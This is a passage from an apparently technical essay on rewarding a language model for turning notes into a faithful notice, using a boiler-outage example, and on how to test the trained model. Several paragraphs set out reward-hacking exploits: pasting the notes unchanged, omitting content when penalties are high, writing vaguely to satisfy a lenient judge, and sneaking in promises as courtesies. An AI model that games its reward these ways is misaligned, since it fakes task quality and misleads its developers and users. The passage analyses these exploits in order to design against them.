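| The five notes, pasted in unchanged | 5 of 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "An engineer will come on Friday" and nothing else | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.2 |

The reward does not penalize the polite sentence, which is its main advantage over F1. If F1 were the reward and the judge counted that sentence as unsupported, precision would fall to 5/6 and the score would fall from 1.0 to 0.91. Training would then gradually remove such sentences.

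The table also shows the first exploit, which is that a model can earn full marks by pasting in the notes. Having a separate judge decide whether the manager could send the text as it stands would work better than banning copied words, since a good notice should keep "hot water" and "Dana". A text that fails should get the lowest score available, not zero, because a usable notice with many additions can score below zero.

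When w is high, the model can score better by writing too little. Suppose each sentence it writes to convey a note has a probability q of also containing an unrequested addition. The sentence's expected value is 1 − wq. If w is set to 5 to reflect the harm of a false promise, the model scores better by leaving the note out whenever q is above 20%. A model that often embellishes would therefore learn to say nothing about the engineer before it learned to leave out "morning". A developer could start with a low w and raise it as additions become rarer, or increase the penalty for omitting an important note such as Dana's name.

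A model can get a high score from a lenient judge by writing vaguely. For example, the following notice contains nothing that the notes contradict or fail to support: "We are sorry about the boiler. Some flats have no hot water. An engineer is coming. If you have problems, please get in touch." A judge that checked only whether each note's topic appeared would count all five notes as included and give the notice 1.0, but a strict judge would count only the apology and give it 0.2. The check for omissions therefore has to require every detail of a note, including the number of flats and the day.

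The exemption for permitted additions can also let unrequested content through. "We hope to have your hot water back very soon" sounds like a courtesy, but residents may read it as a forecast. If the judge accepts it, training will produce more sentences like it. The list of permitted additions should be short and specific, and the judge should treat any promise, offer or instruction as unrequested unless the request allows it.

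Scoring each sentence separately, as Pham and colleagues do, would penalise the specific sentence that contained an addition. An omission has no sentence to penalise, so the part of the reward that covers omissions would still have to apply to the whole text.

### Tests for a trained model

The test notes should come from people and jobs that the training did not cover. He and colleagues tested PIC-LM on 286 biomedical questions, a field it had not been trained on, and its precision was 97.5%, compared with 80.9% for the original Llama. But the input was a list of complete sentences, so a test for expansion also needs real notes. It should include surprising or harmful notes as well, because a model trained to rely on its input may repeat things it would have flagged before training, a risk He and colleagues warn of with PIC-LM.

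Some requests call for new ideas. With the boiler notes, a tester could ask for a notice and then, separately, for "three ways residents could keep warm until Friday". Training should reduce additions in the notice without making the suggestions worse. PIC-LM's training data contained no creative tasks, and He and colleagues leave open whether it can switch between supplied claims and its own knowledge. In a small test of writing styles, they asked it to write "in a negative way" about athletes born in Baltimore. It named the two athletes it had been given, Juan Dixon and the swimmer Michael Phelps, and added that neither represented the best the city had to offer. A user who asks for a negative tone might still not want that opinion published under their name.

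People should also compare the texts for readability, without knowing which model wrote each one, and say which version they would send. In a comparison of this kind by Pham and colleagues, annotators preferred the answer from the model trained on individual sentences in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's answer in 12. Testers should also record length, copied phrases and repeated sentences, since a model's writing can become more faithful but less readable.

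The final scores should come from a judge that was not used in training. Pham and colleagues used a judge from a different model family, two other automatic checkers and human annotators. Every method they tried raised the training reward, but two judge models that compared whole answers did not prefer the answers from any of the simpler methods to the original model's. Human annotators also need to label texts written by the trained model itself.

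The comparison should include the model before this training, given a good instruction such as a specific list of permitted additions. If the trained model adds at least as much unrequested content, the main benefit of the training is that users no longer have to type the instruction.
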